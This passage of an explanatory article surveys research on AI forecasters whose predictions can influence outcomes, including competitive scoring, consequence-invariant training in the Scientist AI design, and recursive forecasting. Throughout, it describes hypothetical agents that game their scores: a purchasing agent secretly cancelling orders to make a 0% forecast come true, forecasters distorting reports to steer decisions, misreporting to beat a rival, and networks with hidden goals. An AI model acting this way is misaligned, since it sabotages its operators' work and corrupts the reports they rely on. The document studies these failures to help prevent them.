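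The method needs at least two comparable cases for each option, so it can't score a forecast about a single bank. It also gives the agent no reason to learn about individual cases. An agent that forecasts the average delivery rate for every order is right on average, so it scores as well as one that investigates each supplier.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson illustrates the danger of influential forecasts with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the hospital asks for a single forecast, a forecaster that optimizes its score will report exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and probably dies, and the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.13. Reporting slightly above 70% would save most of these patients but worsen the score to about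 0.41.

Asking a single forecaster for conditional forecasts doesn't remove its reason to steer. It can falsely report that the risk would be 95% if the hospital gave extra care, and the hospital then withholds the care.

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and give each one its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the results always add up to zero. Suppose both forecasters claim that extra care raises the risk to 95%. The hospital withholds care, and they tie. But either one could do better by truthfully reporting 20%. If the hospital acts on the more favourable forecast for each option, the patient then gets the care. The honest forecaster averages 0.16 and the other 0.72, where lower is better, so the honest one wins by 0.56 points.

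A forecaster also gains nothing by pushing the hospital towards predictable patients or treatments, since that would improve its rivals' scores by the same amount. Hudson proves that the decision-maker chooses the best option in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition has this property, so a developer is unlikely to get it by accident. Unlike paying for good decisions, this approach doesn't require the decision-maker to put a value on each outcome.

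A large number of options is not a serious obstacle. A company with 1,000 possible suppliers could split the list in half, ask the forecasters which half is better, keep that half and repeat, which takes about ten rounds.

Hudson tested the idea on the small neural networks described earlier, which learned to distort forecasts when training rewarded influence. In one version, each network competed against an identical copy of itself. In another, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts, which competed with each other. In both versions, accuracy across all eight actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition between slightly different forecasts also removed distortions that networks had already learned, faster and more completely than training with no reward for influence. These results held when Hudson changed the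 scoring rule, the decision rule and the number of competitors, but all these tests used an artificial environment.

**Unequal information.** The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. When they don't, an agent can beat its rival by misreporting, as in this invented example. Two agents know that supplier A has a 45% chance of delivering. Only one of them knows that supplier B has a 10% chance, and its rival honestly estimates 50%. The manager averages their forecasts and chooses the supplier with the higher average. If the informed agent is honest, B's average is 30%, the manager chooses A, and the agents tie. If the informed agent reports 41% for B, the average rises to 45.5% and the manager chooses B. The informed agent then beats its rival by about 0.06 points, because its false forecast is still closer to the truth than its rival's 50%.

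Acting on the more favourable forecast would not help here, because the manager would ignore the informed agent's 10% and choose B based on the rival's 50%. Hudson's networks disagreed slightly and still learned to be honest, but none of them had important information that its competitor lacked. An overseer would have to check that competing agents receive the same messages and records.

### When the forecaster can also act

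These scoring rules were designed for forecasters whose only influence is through what they report, but the purchasing agent can also cancel the order. Suppose the valves have a 50% chance of arriving. The table shows how much the agent gains on average by secretly canceling the order and forecasting 0%, compared with leaving the order alone and honestly forecasting 50%. It also shows the gain from useful research, such as calling the depot and learning whether the chance is 90% or 10%.

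| Scoring method | Gain from secret cancellation | Gain from research |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Flat pay with audits of honesty | 0 | 0 |
| Scoring one sealed forecast in twenty | 0.0125 | 0.008 |
| Charging only for inaccuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Competition with an uninformed rival | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Paying 1 point for delivery, with accuracy weighted at 0.2 | −0.45 | 0.03 |

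The methods in the first five rows can't reduce the reward for sabotage without reducing the reward for research by the same proportion, because they don't distinguish between the two. Sealing the forecast doesn't help either, because the cancelled valves won't arrive whether or not anyone reads it. Rewarding the agent for deliveries is the only method that penalizes sabotage while still rewarding research, but it also gives the agent a reason to record deliveries that never happened.

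Competition reduces the agent's stake in the outcome after it submits a forecast. If it reports 70% and its rival reports 60%, a delivery is worth 0.20 points to it instead of the usual 0.40. If both report the same forecast, a delivery is worth nothing to it. But if the agent secretly cancels an order before forecasting, it knows something its rival doesn't and wins by the full 0.25 points. The company could remove that advantage by showing both agents the order log before they forecast.

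Penalizing only inaccuracy also leaves a small incentive to steer. An agent that has given each of ten orders a 70% chance of arriving can score better than an honest forecaster by arranging for exactly seven to arrive. Its estimated penalty would be about −0.023, because the correction for luck subtracts the error expected from chance even though the agent arranged the result.

### Training that ignores the effects of forecasts

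A developer could also avoid rewarding influence during training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI, in which a neural network learns to predict without acquiring any preference about what happens. The network learns from a fixed set of data, and its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign after seeing that data. The data separates established facts from claims, so a supplier's statement that valves had shipped is treated as a different kind of evidence from a warehouse scan.

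The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means developers may not reward, penalize or select a version of the network because of what its published forecasts cause, whether they observe those effects or predict them. The daily training on live questions described earlier would break this rule if the model could influence the answers, and so would keeping the version with the best record in live use. The network may still learn to predict the consequences of forecasts, including its own, as long as training doesn't favour some consequences over others.

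Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should not change how training treats the network. They illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of going up equals the published forecast but is kept between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A network could steer the number towards 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. The symmetry rules this out, because any pull towards 10 on one side of zero requires an equal pull towards −10 on the other. But it allows a network that always pulls the number towards zero. The researchers acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to verify the symmetry from a network's behaviour.

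**Self-fulfilling forecasts.** Separate code, rather than the network, chooses between forecasts that would each come true if published. For each candidate forecast, the code uses the network to predict the event's probability if that forecast were published, and keeps the candidates that match. If there are several, it chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the bank-run example, it could publish 10% instead of 90%. The code also withholds any forecast that the network predicts would raise the odds of a specified harm too much, compared with publishing nothing.

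When no forecast would come true, the code can publish the one that comes closest. In the simplified epidemic example, that forecast is 50%, and the epidemic happens after the code publishes it. The check for harm might not block this forecast, because publishing nothing also leads to an epidemic. Designers would need another rule for such cases, and an overseer would have to examine that rule.

**The safety bound.** Bengio and colleagues prove that, at any point in training, the probability of having produced a dangerous network is at most

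C × R.

A network is dangerous if publishing its forecasts, with the harm check in place, would raise the odds of the specified harm above a set limit. R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialized networks that fit the training target about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

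The proof is short, but nobody can calculate R or C directly. The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. For example, a network that checks a mental health chatbot's replies might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users before the chatbot severely harmed those users. If 1% of networks made each error and the errors were independent, the share of networks making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers present this only as an illustration. The assumption of independence is doubtful because a single general flaw, such as underrating the danger of flattery, could cause a network to make thousands of these errors.

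The bound is also less relevant to harms that need only one mistake, such as a false forecast that could start a bank run or a cancelled order that could stop a factory. Even for larger harms, the argument assumes that the ideal reasoner's own forecasts would be safe to publish with the harm check in place. It measures danger by that reasoner's beliefs, so it can miss hazards that the data doesn't reveal. Bengio and colleagues have not yet built the system or specified how to sort all the data into facts and claims. They suggest that testers could search for dangerous networks among those with similar training scores. Such a search could refute a claim that R is small by finding many of these networks, but it could not prove the claim.

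**Hidden goals.** A network trained only to predict might still develop a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would have to make a rare, coordinated pattern of errors to pursue that goal, and that nothing in training would reward it for doing so. Their design also makes the network assign probabilities to the written claims behind an answer, which should expose some hidden reasoning, but they concede that the network could hold beliefs it never puts into words. Their reply therefore depends largely on dangerous networks being as rare as they argue, which they have not established.

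**Later datasets.** Another objection is that once people use the system, its forecasts will change the world, and the next dataset will contain the results. Bengio and colleagues allow this, provided those results enter a later training run as ordinary observations. The current network gets no reward for shaping them, because its data is fixed. An overseer would need to check how developers choose between successive versions, since favouring designs whose forecasts came true would reward influence again. The later data should also record which forecasts people saw. Otherwise, the next network might learn to attribute a bank's failure to weakness when a forecast had started the bank run.

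The bound covers only the predictor, not an agent built around it. The purchasing company would still have to keep the predictor away from the orders, as the rule modelled on Kalshi's requires.

### Forecasting the next forecast

*Recursive forecasting*, a blog post by Arun that Redwood Research published in April 2026, addresses a different problem. A model may act only to gain rewards that arrive soon after it answers. If its developers can't wait months to grade a long-range forecast, they may grade how convincing it looks, and the model may learn to write impressive reasoning instead of forecasting well.

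Arun's proposal divides a long forecast into short steps. For a November election, the developer asks the model in August what it will answer in September, in September what it will answer in October, and in October who will win. The developer scores each answer against the next one, and the last against the result. A model that expects its later self to correct any mistakes should give its best estimate of the final result from the start. Arun reports no experiments.

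The method does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a model whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules over the next six months. The model forecasts that most will speed up. Each company decides it can't risk being the only slow one, so they all speed up and the forecast comes true. Arun mentions two possible remedies: asking what would happen in a world without such forecasters, and building models that ignore their forecasts' effect on other people's behaviour. Both have problems and would need adapting.

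The chain also depends on a trustworthy final result. If AI systems could eventually control the rewards or falsify the evidence, the model might predict what those systems would reward instead of what would happen. The model must also expect the developer to carry out the later scoring. If it expects its later answers to be biased, for instance towards optimism, the bias can build up from step to step until training corrects it.

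Arun warns that self-fulfilling forecasts may become much harder to deal with if the AI acts in the world between forecasts. Suppose the purchasing agent must forecast a delivery due in three months, and it cares only about this month's reward. A score that arrives after three months gives it no reason to interfere, but monthly scoring does, because the agent can cancel the order in August, forecast 0% at every step, and get a perfect score each time. The company could prevent this by using the agent only for forecasting, but Arun notes that this may severely limit its usefulness when there are long gaps between forecasts.
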